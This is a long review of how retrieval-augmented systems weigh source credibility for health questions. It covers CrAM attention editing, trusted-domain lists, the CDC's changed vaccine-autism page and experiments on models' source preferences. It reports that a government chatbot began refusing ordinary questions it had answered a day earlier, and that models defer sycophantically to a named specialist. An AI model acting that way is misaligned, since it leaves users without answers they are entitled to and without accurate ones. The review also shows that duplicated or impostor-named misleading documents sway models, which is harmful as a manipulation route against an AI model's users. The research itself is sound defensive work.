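Systems do much better at this task when they know the right answer. In the 2021 track, the best fully automatic system, which could not use the known answers to the questions, had a compatibility difference of 0.043, while the best system that did use them reached 0.259. Zhang and colleagues report these figures in *Learning Trustworthy Web Sources to Derive Correct Answers and Reduce Health Misinformation in Search* (2022) and tried to close the gap using source credibility. They used other health questions with known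 answers to learn which websites tended to be right. From those sites, they predicted the answers to the 2021 questions with 76% accuracy, then promoted the pages that agreed with the predictions, which raised the difference to 0.129.

Zhang and colleagues' result is better evidence for source scores than the 120-document test, because their scores came from the sites' records on medical questions and nobody had labelled the bad pages in advance. Their system also used credibility to work out which answer was probably right, then judged each page by its answer. An accurate page from an obscure site could therefore still rank well.

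### Labels and background information in the prompt

Once the pages are in the prompt, a developer can still label each one with its score. Pan and colleagues found that models responded only weakly to such labels without training. Later tests in *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the response varies a lot between models. They gave three small models four Wikipedia passages and one misleading article per question, with ideal scores of 10 for each passage and 1 for the article. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, adding the scores to the prompt raised the share of exactly correct answers from 36.8% to 53.5% for Llama 3 8B, but lowered it from 28.0% to 23.1% for the older Llama 2 13B. Current models follow instructions far better than either of these, so they would probably make more use of the labels, but developers should still test this on the model they plan to use.

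A bare number also gives the model no reason for the rating. Ge and colleagues therefore supplied a short description of the outlet behind each passage, covering its factual record, its bias and any history of misinformation. They took ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check where it had them. For other outlets, a language model searched the web and wrote the description.

They built a dataset of claims on which web pages disagree. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over comments by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported it as true, while the BBC reported that Pogba was taking legal action over the story. The researchers started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had settled, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results for it. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed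 a conflict for 287.

Ge and colleagues used the background information at three stages. They removed passages from outlets with low credibility, added credibility to the ranking score, or put the descriptions in the prompt. One version of the prompt asked the model to ignore unreliable sources. Another asked it to answer from each passage separately, with reasons, and then settle the disagreements. They conclude that using source credibility well significantly improves the models' verdicts. They report macro F1 as well as accuracy because the correct answer is "no" for about 80% of the 611 questions.

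The dataset also shows that people judge outlets poorly without background information, which is a reason to provide it. Human annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check considered unreliable. But those made up only 30% of all the misleading sources. The rest had no such warning, so a model that relied on Media Bias/Fact Check would have had no basis for flagging them.

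### Lowering the model's attention to doubtful pages

Deng and colleagues' method, CrAM, changes how the model processes documents, so it doesn't rely on the model to interpret a credibility label. A language model contains hundreds of components called attention heads. As the model processes each word or piece of a word, every head assigns weights to the text so far. The weights add up to one, and words with higher weights have more influence on what comes next. CrAM reduces the weights on doubtful documents, but only in the heads that contribute most to carrying their errors into the output.

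To find those heads, the researchers used 100 questions from each dataset, separate from the test questions. Each question came with several good documents, one misleading document and the wrong answer that it supported. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the probability, P₀, that the model gives the wrong answer.
2. Make one head ignore the misleading document, leave every other head alone, and measure the probability again. Call it P₁.
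3. Calculate P₀ − P₁, which is that head's contribution to the error, and average it over all the questions.
4. Repeat for every head, rank the heads by their contributions, and use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top ones to modify.

When a user asks a question, CrAM rescales the credibility scores of the retrieved documents:

c_i = (s_i − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

where s_i is document i's score, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores in the set. In each chosen head, it multiplies the attention on every word of document i by c_i. Words outside the documents, including the question, keep their full weight. It then scales all the weights so that they add up to one again.

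Suppose an attention head gives 0.4 of its attention to the parent's question about fever and 0.2 to each of the three pages. The source-type priors are 0.9 for the health service, 0.6 for the commercial publisher and 0.3 for the seller, which rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying each page's attention by its rescaled prior leaves 0.2 for the health service, 0.1 for the publisher and 0 for the seller. The question keeps its 0.4. Scaling these weights to sum to 1 gives 0.57 for the question, 0.29 for the health service and 0.14 for the publisher.

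The rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring document zero, however good it is. If two hospitals' pages scored 0.90 and 0.88, the chosen heads would give no weight to the page with 0.88. With the JAMA priors, they would give full weight to the supplement seller and none to the public health service. If all the scores were equal, the formula would divide by zero, so a developer would need a separate rule for that case.

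The table gives the share of TriviaQA questions that each model answered exactly right, using ideal scores.

| Model | No documents | Four good documents | With a misleading one added | Scores in the prompt | CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 28.0% | 55.3% | 25.0% | 27.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.4% | 62.5% | 28.0% | 23.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.7% | 64.3% | 36.8% | 53.5% | 64.4% |

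With one misleading document among five, all three models did worse than with no documents. CrAM recovered nearly all of the loss. But with ideal scores, the developer could delete the misleading document and get the results in the "four good documents" column. Those are as good as CrAM's or slightly better for every model except Llama 3, where CrAM leads by 0.1 points.

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, CrAM did beat using the four good documents alone, by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the misleading articles mentioned the right answer. For example, an article might state that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, which puts Röntgen's name in the model's input even if the model gives the claim little weight.

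The stronger argument for CrAM comes from tests with imperfect scores, where deleting documents risks losing good ones. The researchers had GPT-3.5 score every document and repeated the comparison. For all three models and both sets of questions, CrAM did better than ordinary RAG, than including the scores in the prompt, and than deleting documents that scored below a threshold. The scores may still have been more accurate than they would be in practice, because GPT-3.5 had also written the misleading articles and all the good passages came from Wikipedia. Those two kinds of text are easier to tell apart than a more credible health website and a less credible one. With ideal scores, CrAM also beat a version of Llama 2 13B that Pan and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow credibility labels.

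CrAM requires access to a model's internal weights, so developers can use it with an open-weight model they run themselves but not with a commercial model they access through prompts. Reranking and labels work with both.

### Lists of trusted domains

Many developers will want something simpler than a score, such as a list of domains that the system may use. In medicine, such a list has the advantage that anyone can read it and object to it, and the system treats a site the same way from one day to the next. The list is also hard to game, because a supplement company can add a doctor's name to its page in minutes but can't register a .gov address.

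A fixed list of approved sites excludes any site its compilers didn't think of. A support group for a rare disease may have the best practical advice on it but no official status. Small clinics and new charities have the same problem, and they can't improve their position by publishing better pages. A ranking formula can still return an excellent match that has a weak prior, whereas a fixed list gives every unlisted site a prior of zero.

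Lists also tend to work best in the language of the people who write them. A rule that accepts .gov and .edu addresses covers American agencies and universities but misses Germany's public health institute at rki.de and France's national health insurer at ameli.fr. A parent who asks in German might then get an answer translated from American advice, with the wrong brand names, vaccination schedule and emergency number. If the list contains nothing in the parent's language, the system may answer from the model's memory instead. Developers can reduce this problem by having clinicians in each country choose the sites, though that is slow and someone has to keep every list up to date.

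### When an official page departs from medical consensus

A list of trusted domains depends on publishers' reliability changing slowly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would almost certainly be on such a list, but in November 2025 it reversed the position on its web page about vaccines and autism. Good Morning America quotes the earlier version, where the agency said that studies had shown no link between the two. In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that no research has excluded infant vaccines as a possible cause. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. Chief Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told *The New York Times* he had pushed for the change.

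The agency bases its position on the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. It cites official reviews from 1991 to 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, the agency acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association, but objects that the studies were observational, looked back at past records and might have missed vulnerable subgroups. The health department has begun its own assessment of the causes of autism.

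Medical organisations rejected the change at once. In the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), more than 40 organisations called the link an "outdated, disproven idea" and cited more than 25 years of international research. The signatories included the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Medical Association and the Autism Society of America.

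The medical organisations have a much stronger case. The agency is right that researchers have studied some infant vaccines less than MMR, but a gap in the research isn't evidence of harm. No vaccine could meet the "ruled out" standard either, since no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. Kennedy's own research had not produced evidence of a link by August 2026, according to *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

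Most scoring methods in use would not detect the reversal. The CDC page has the same government address, so its prior stays at 0.90. Its numbered references satisfy the JAMA benchmark for attribution, and DISCERN gives a publication credit for acknowledging uncertainty. With the priors from the reranking experiment, a report from a medical society gets 0.70. If a system using CrAM retrieved only that report and the CDC page, it would rescale the report's score to 0 and the page's to 1, and the chosen attention heads would give the report no weight.

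A rule that accepts only .gov sources would also exclude the version of the CDC page that agreed with the consensus. Pharmacy Times cites that version, from December 2024, through restoredcdc.org, an archive outside the government's domain.

The new page poses another problem for retrieval because it still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", followed by an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. A system that cuts pages into chunks may separate the heading from the text below it and from the footnote. Two systems could then cite the same official page for opposite answers, and each citation would appear to support its answer.

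America.gov, the US government's chatbot, relies only on official sources. Gounder (2026) reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the White House launched it on September 29, 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder, a physician, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. The chatbot got some right and some wrong, and its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs.

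Official sources can also contradict the officials in charge of them. President Trump had claimed that the United States required "72 jabs" for children. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that the US government's new AI chatbot said there was no such requirement. The chatbot drew on CDC material about protecting children from 14 diseases before the age of two, and explained that combination vaccines mean fewer injections. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that the chatbot's early answers generally followed the evidence in government records, even against the administration's claims. Governments publish a lot of material, and most of it stays the same when a health secretary rewrites one page.

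But the chatbot's answers changed within a day. On September 29, it told users that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. On September 30, it declined to answer the same question, calling it political commentary. Legum saw it refuse a question about grocery prices on the afternoon of the launch and answer similar ones that evening. Legum blames the administration, while The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings. Either way, a published list of sources would not have revealed the change, because the operator also controls which questions the system answers.

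A developer can keep official sources and still guard against a page like the CDC's. The system can store a dated copy of each trusted page and alert a clinician when the page's main conclusion changes. It can also compare the page with other bodies that have reviewed the same evidence and, if they disagree, lower the source's score on that subject alone, so the CDC's advice on food poisoning would keep its high score. This comparison would not have caught official bodies' delay in recognizing that COVID-19 is airborne, because they shared that delay. For disputes like the one over autism, the system can also tell the reader that the CDC has changed its position, that the main medical societies reject the change, and that the evidence supports the societies.

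## The source preferences that models already have

Models already treat sources unequally before a developer adds credibility scores. A model has a source preference if changing only the name attached to a piece of information changes how often the model uses it. The term describes a pattern in the output and implies nothing about what the model wants. If a model already favours government pages, giving those pages a high prior counts their reputation twice. If it tends to follow whichever claim appears most often, ranking sources carefully may have little effect.

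Counting citations can't isolate a model's source preferences. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), medical institutions made up 30.6% of the health sources that ChatGPT cited, and government bodies 19.3%. A system that cited its search results at random would produce the same figures if the results came in those proportions. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) comes closer to isolating these preferences because it compares the evidence that people and language models chose for notes on health posts. The models favoured institutions and agencies, while people used more news, social media and general health portals. But the people and the models may have been choosing from different pages.

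### Relevance before references

The first well-known experiment on what persuades a model omitted the sources' names. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides and extracted the most relevant passage from each. They then gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and told it to use only those texts. They repeated this with many pairings, in both orders, and calculated each passage's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

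They then edited the passages to see what changed the win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should have no effect. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a more objective tone did no better than the control, and sometimes did worse. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Among the unedited passages, those more similar to the question also tended to have higher win rates for every model except GPT-4.

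The invented supplement seller's list of journal articles would probably not have helped it persuade these models, but a careful health page's references wouldn't have helped either. Stuffing a page with words from the question would have helped. The models, which included LLaMA-2 Chat and an early version of Claude, are several generations old. Wan and colleagues also withheld the web addresses, so their results show how models responded to features of the text, but not how they respond to a publisher's name.

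### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) describes an experiment in which the source's name was the only useful clue. The researchers started with 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and products, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of contradictory records. One record might give a building's capacity as 250 and the other as 280. Because the entities were fictional, no model could have learned the answer in training. The researchers also removed implausible alternatives.

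The sources were fictional too. They were government agencies (such as a town's civil registry), newspapers (such as a town's *Herald*), private individuals (such as Natalie Kennedy) and social media accounts (such as @GrantedMortal7505). Each model received the two records as tables and had to choose answer A or B. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each letter, first without sources and then with them. The preference for the source of answer A is

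SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when table A is attributed to the registry and table B to the social media account, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over the whole dataset and presented every pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever table comes first or last.

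In a test of 13 open-weight models from four families, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, every model favoured a record with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. The models agreed closely, and 11 of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

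A forced choice can exaggerate a preference because the model has to pick an answer even when there is no good reason to choose either. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is arguably the right answer when two unsourced records conflict. Most models gave it a low probability, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same order of sources. A few of the larger models gave it a higher probability, including Qwen2.5 32B, which averaged 59% without sources and 46% with them.

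### Two copies outweigh a government record

The models' ranking of sources looks sensible, but it was easy to overturn. The researchers paired one government record with a conflicting claim from social media, where they expected the ranking to be hardest to overturn, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in preference | Side the models favoured |
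|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different account | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables, both from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |

Repetition seems to have influenced the models' preferences much more than the number of people who agreed. Adding another account's name to a single table made little difference, but pasting in the same account's table twice reversed the preference in every model. This is almost the opposite of what the evidence warrants, since a second independent account gives a claim some support and a repeated copy adds none.

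The size of the original preference for government sources helps to explain why every model switched sides. The effect of repetition had to exceed that preference in each model, so the preference must have averaged less than 34 points. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, it was only 3.4 points.

Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B worked much better. A developer can also delete exact copies before the model reads them, although Schuster and colleagues note that real collections are harder to clean than their tables. The experiment used identical tables, so it doesn't show how strongly models respond to paraphrases.

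### Asking a model which sources it trusts

Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which sources were more credible, for example a named newspaper or a named person, without showing them the conflicting records. They compared the replies with the models' behaviour on 15 contrasts between sources, such as government against newspaper or older against younger people. With 13 models, that made 195 cases.

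In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38 cases, or about one in five, the model had a significant preference in one direction when it resolved conflicts and in the other when asked outright. For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured information from younger people over information from older people, and both reversed that preference when asked.

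The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. Perhaps models give a conventional opinion about credibility when asked directly, but rely on it less when reading records. Wan and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that models' ratings of how convincing a passage was bore little relation to its win rate. A developer who asks a model to rank its sources may therefore get a reasonable list that poorly predicts the model's answers.

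### Particular outlets, journals and shops

Experiments with invented sources show how a model treats newspapers in general, but a real system retrieves articles from specific outlets, such as the BBC or Fox News. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. Each model chose between texts that had the same meaning but different source names, for example by picking the news story with the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and ranked the sources similarly, while smaller ones, such as Llama 3.2 1B, had weaker preferences.

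An even split between the outlets isn't obviously the right result on this test. If two stories have the same content and the question is about journalistic standards, the outlet's name is the only relevant information left, and a person would probably use it too.

Some of the preferences clearly depended on the subject. When the models chose readings for a seminar, they picked a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health and 19% of the time if it was computer vision. Models also responded fairly consistently to a journal's h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles.

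Other credentials had less sensible effects. Some models favoured outlets with more followers and others those with fewer. Giving an outlet's age could have a different effect from giving the year it was founded, although the two convey the same fact. The form of a name also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this weak link between names and identities.

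They also tested articles that differed in content. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed the choices. Right-leaning articles did well under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so much of the models' apparent political preference was a preference for certain publishers. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased the skew.

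### Choosing from live search results

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what the model read. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, instead let 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, run their own web searches. The models acted as agents, deciding what to search for and which results to select. They handled 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results with a title, a short extract and a web address. An agent could select any number of results or search again, but it couldn't open the pages.

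Selection counts alone would be misleading here, because a shop might win by having better products or appearing higher on the page. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

1. A language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing its source. The researchers then paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.
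2. They rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position. A list of ten results needed ten runs. They then compared the two results in each pair at the same position.
3. They turned the outcomes into a rating for each site using the Bradley–Terry model, which works rather like chess ratings. A plain average would flatter a site that mostly appeared beside unpopular ones, and the ratings correct for this.

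If β is a site's rating and the average site has a rating of zero, the model gives three possible outcomes the following relative weights:

- The agent selects only this site's result: exp(β)
- The agent selects only the average site's result: 1
- The agent selects both or neither: ν exp(β/2)

The researchers estimate ν, which controls how common ties are, from the data. The preference score, τ, is the probability of the first outcome minus the probability of the second:

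τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν exp(β/2))

If exp(β) and ν are both 2, the agent selects only this site's result 34% of the time and only the average site's result 17% of the time, which gives a preference score of 17 percentage points.

Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas. Across the 12 models, Walmart's score ranged from +11 to +25 points and Booking.com's from +6 to +21. Half the models avoided Expedia, which also sells hotel rooms. For ten of the 12 most common sites, no two models had opposite preferences. These preferences don't seem to fade as models improve. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, and Khan and colleagues found that larger models did too.

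### When the worse item wins

The researchers next paired results that met the same requirements, except that the better result met one more. They counted the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

| Site with the worse result | Site with the better result | Worse result selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

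Song and colleagues used the same runs to classify the sites and to calculate these figures, so some contrast in this direction was to be expected, and its size is more informative. The 19% for neutral sites is how often an agent selects the worse result for other reasons, including mistakes by the judge. A favourable pair of sites more than tripled that rate and was usually enough to outweigh one of the user's requirements.

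The figures still don't prove that the name caused the choice, because an agent might favour Walmart's extracts, for instance, for being clearer than its rivals'. To test this, the researchers hid the web addresses and every mention of a site's name in the same lists. Restoring this information raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models compared, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. Some preference remained when the names were hidden, probably because of differences in the content.

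In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of equally good results and swapped their sources without changing the titles or extracts. The table shows the share of choices that went to the result with the preferred source, minus the share that went to the other.

| Task | Smallest difference among the 12 models | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19 points | 65 points |
| Accommodation | 3 points | 24 points |
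| Academic papers | 9 points | 21 points |

With the content balanced, a difference of 65 points means that a model chose the preferred name about 82% of the time, assuming it always chose one of the two. The effect was significant for all 12 models on shopping and academic papers, but on accommodation it was too small to rule out chance for a few of them.

### How training can create a shortcut

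Models could absorb such preferences from their training text, but how often an outlet is mentioned doesn't explain them well. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had higher counts than the BBC and CNN, but the models ranked it low and the other two high. Later training also matters, since two models built from the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences.

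Song and colleagues created a preference that the models did not already have. They invented pairs of shops with meaningless names, such as Kelto and Varnis, and attached the names to real product listings. They then trained three small models on 5,000 examples using direct preference optimisation, a common method that makes the better of two responses more probable relative to the worse one. The better response always chose the product that met more of the user's requirements.

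Kelto's name was on the better product in 80% of the examples in one version of the training data, 20% in another, and 50% in a balanced version. After training, the researchers tested the models on pairs of products that met the requirements equally well. They repeated the experiment with Amazon against three real competitors.

| How often the source had the better product in training | Invented source chosen in equal pairs | Amazon chosen in equal pairs |
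|---|---|---|
| No such training | About 50% | 54–63% |
| 50% | About 50% | 50–52% |
| 80% | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| 20% | 25–29% | 18–25% |

The models learned to use the name Kelto as a shortcut, although nobody rewarded them for choosing it. The name is the same every time and matches the right answer in four training examples out of five, while finding the better product without it requires checking each requirement against the listing. Giving the name some weight therefore improves the training score, and that weight remains when the name no longer carries any information.

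A health model could learn shortcuts in the same way. If raters usually prefer answers that cite a national health agency because those answers are usually better, training on their ratings could teach the model to favour the agency's name, even if the raters don't care about the name.

Balanced training removed the existing preference for Amazon, but it also removes real information about which sources are more reliable. If one source is right in 80% of its disagreements with another, a model trained on artificially balanced examples will not learn that.

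### Sensible prior or bias

Khan and colleagues decline to call the preferences good or bad in themselves, and Schuster and colleagues argue that no order of sources is right in every context. Both positions are fair, but a source's record is still legitimate evidence before a model has weighed the text. A preference for government pages is a reasonable starting point on most medical questions, since studies from the pandemic's first year found fewer inaccuracies in government sources than in posts by independent users. The preference becomes a bias when a model gives it more weight than the record justifies. The odds rule for page markers also applies here, so a model should multiply the odds from the sources' records by the strength of the evidence in the texts.

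Suppose a government page and a blog disagree about whether a children's medicine is still on sale. If government pages have been right in four out of five such disagreements, the odds start at 4 to 1 for the government page. But the blog reproduces a recall notice from last week, and the government page is a year old. If that evidence favours the blog by 10 to 1, the final odds are 10 to 4 for the blog, or a 71% chance that it is right. A model that always followed the more official source would be wrong in most cases like this one. Ignoring source names would avoid that error, but it would make the model less accurate when the texts gave little reason to prefer one over the other.

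By this standard, the preference for NEJM on health topics but not on computer vision looks like a good prior. Reversing a preference because the same table appears twice is a plain error. The 68% figure for worse results is harder to judge, because an agent might choose Walmart for reasons the list of requirements doesn't cover, such as reliable delivery. But the user explicitly asked for the missing feature, and a general reputation is a weak reason to give it up.

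Song and colleagues found one case in which agents relied on a prior belief about a shop. When a user asked for a certain price and the listing didn't show one, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying it usually had low prices. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preferred shop's share in all five models tested, by between 3 and 28 points. This is consistent with models using what they believe about a shop to fill in a missing price. But Qwen3.5 27B still chose the preferred shop about 94% of the time when both listings showed the price, so missing prices explain only a small part of its preference.

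General instructions to ignore the source have mostly failed. Telling the agents that a web address had no relation to price barely changed their choices, and Khan and colleagues found much the same when they told models not to favour any news source. Specific instructions had more effect. Agents chose the shop they had been avoiding more often after reading that it was usually cheap. When Khan and colleagues tested models with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. For a health system, this suggests telling the model what to look for, such as the date of the evidence, although neither study tested that.

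### From shops and invented records to health

None of the three main experiments on named sources measured whether a model gave correct medical answers. The invented records remove the model's own knowledge, but models know a lot about common health questions. The forced choices stop the model from explaining that the sources disagree, which is often the best answer to a patient. Shopping is even less like answering medical questions, because a shop's name is a clue to price and delivery, and a product can meet a request without anyone having to decide what is true. The academic searches are the closest match to medical questions, and swapping names there had a moderate effect.

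Direct tests on medical questions do find that authority influences models, though most of them cite the authority in the user's message rather than in a retrieved page. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, five models diagnosed cases after reading a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was attributed to a specialist, the odds of a model agreeing with it were 2.92 times as high, and the models' combined accuracy was 35.5%. The models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) compared endorsements from people at four levels of expertise on mathematical, legal and medical questions, and found that endorsements from people with more expertise influenced models more.

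A much larger study of medical misinformation is harder to interpret. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes misled 20 language models more often than mistakes in social media conversations did. In one example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted a note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. But the hospital notes contained newly invented recommendations, while the social media material used common myths from Reddit. The models' training data probably included those myths along with corrections, so the difference may be partly due to how familiar the falsehoods were, not where they appeared.

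The tone of a claim may matter more than Wan and colleagues' results suggest. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), an assertive tone had the largest effect of the factors tested when users supplied false information. The results needn't conflict, because a confident tone may affect a model more when it comes from a user than when it comes from a web page.

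Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the source and the quality of the evidence separately, and used real health topics. They asked four models how strongly they agreed with 12 health claims, on a seven-point scale. Each model then read a counter-claim, which the researchers attributed to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO). They also described the supporting evidence at one of four levels, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. Their measure of how far a model moved is

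TE = (steps moved towards the counter-claim) / (a × e)

where a is the source's level of authority and e is the level of the evidence, each from 1 to 4. A move of two steps scores 2 for a Reddit user with a pilot study but only 0.125 for the WHO with a large trial. The average therefore depends heavily on how models respond to weak sources, and it doesn't show directly how much the WHO's name adds. The researchers do report separately that when the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source produced larger shifts on its own.

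The models' positions barely changed on clearly false claims, with average scores between 0.02 and 0.26. Some shifted a little on genetically modified food and 5G when the counter-claim came from a high-authority source, but none reversed. The shifts were larger on claims that exaggerated a real effect, and in most cases larger still on broadly sound claims stated in absolute terms. Some of these shifts may have been improvements, since a model that strongly agrees with an absolute statement should soften its position when given good evidence against it.

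These results suggest that a prestigious source name influences a model less when the model already knows the subject. If so, a government page that repeats a well-known myth would have less effect than the tests with invented records imply. The name would matter most on subjects the model knows little about, such as a newly approved drug or last week's change in a recommended dose, which are also the subjects where people most need retrieval.

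## Training a model to weigh credibility

Models pick up source preferences from ordinary training, but a developer can also deliberately train a model to weigh credibility. The developer can teach it to use credibility labels supplied by another program, as the best-known method does, or to judge sources itself. Developers also train search agents with rewards, but they mostly reward correct answers and citations that support the text, and seldom reward the use of good sources.

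### Following supplied labels

Pan and colleagues wanted models to respond to labels such as "high credibility" in the prompt. Their method, Credibility-aware Generation, converts existing question-answering datasets into training examples in three steps:

1. A retrieval program scores documents, or single sentences, for relevance to the question and sorts them into high, medium and low credibility.
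2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer. It writes an explanation of the answer that refers to both the content and the labels.
3. The explanation replaces the original answer in the training example.

GPT-3.5 was itself poor at using credibility labels, so the researchers gave it the answer and asked only for a justification. They then fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce the explanations by minimising

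L = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x, {[c_j, d_j]}, y_1 … y_{i−1})

where x is the question, each document d_j has a label c_j, and y_i is the next piece of the explanation. The loss is low when the model gives each correct piece a high probability. The labels appear only on the input side of the formula, so the model practises using them and never has to produce one. If the invented supplement seller's page arrives with the label "high", this training gives the model no reason to doubt it.

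The paper reports about 15,000 training examples, although its breakdown adds up to 27,440. Nearly half of those come from PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.

For testing, the researchers combined seven datasets into a benchmark that covers general questions, questions about recent news, and news questions with fake articles mixed in. They set the labels in the benchmark with the rule

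c = min(max(R − floor(T / t), 1), S)

where R is relevance from 1 to 3, T is the document's age, t is how long news on that question stays current, and S is the source's reliability from 1 to 3. "Floor" means rounding down. Suppose a highly relevant article is seven weeks old and the limit is one month. Its relevance of 3 drops to 2. If it comes from an unreliable site, its final label is 1, because the rule takes the lower of the two numbers.

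The table shows how often the output contained the correct answer. In the news test, four out of five documents were outdated or irrelevant, and in the last column three out of four articles were fake.

| Model | General questions (HotpotQA) | Recent news | News with fake articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no labels | 28.0% | 43.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, labels in the prompt | 37.6% | 48.6% | 21.3% |
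| Llama 2 7B, labels and training | 50.9% | 82.6% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no labels | 28.8% | 59.8% | 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B, labels in the prompt | 27.4% | 67.9% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B, labels and training | 50.2% | 83.5% | 61.3% |

These gains are large, and they carried over to labels that reflected dates and reliability, although the training labels had reflected only relevance. The models therefore seem to have learned to follow labels in general. But the explanations may account for some of the gains. The researchers trained a comparison model on the same data without labels, but they also replaced the explanations with the original short answers, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

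Better labels would have helped further. On MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that each need several documents, the trained Llama 2 7B scored 34.0% with labels from the retrieval program and 62.6% when the researchers labelled exactly the right passages as highly credible. A developer who uses this method still has to get a good credibility score from somewhere else, which is difficult.

### Teaching a model to discount repetition

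Schuster and colleagues tackled a narrower fault. The models they tested preferred government records to social media posts, but switched sides when the same post appeared twice. The researchers corrected this in Gemma 3 4B by distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Both models start out as the same Gemma. The teacher stays frozen, while the student has a small set of extra weights that training can change. The student learns by minimising

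L = 0.2 × D(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(U)) + 0.8 × D(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(R))

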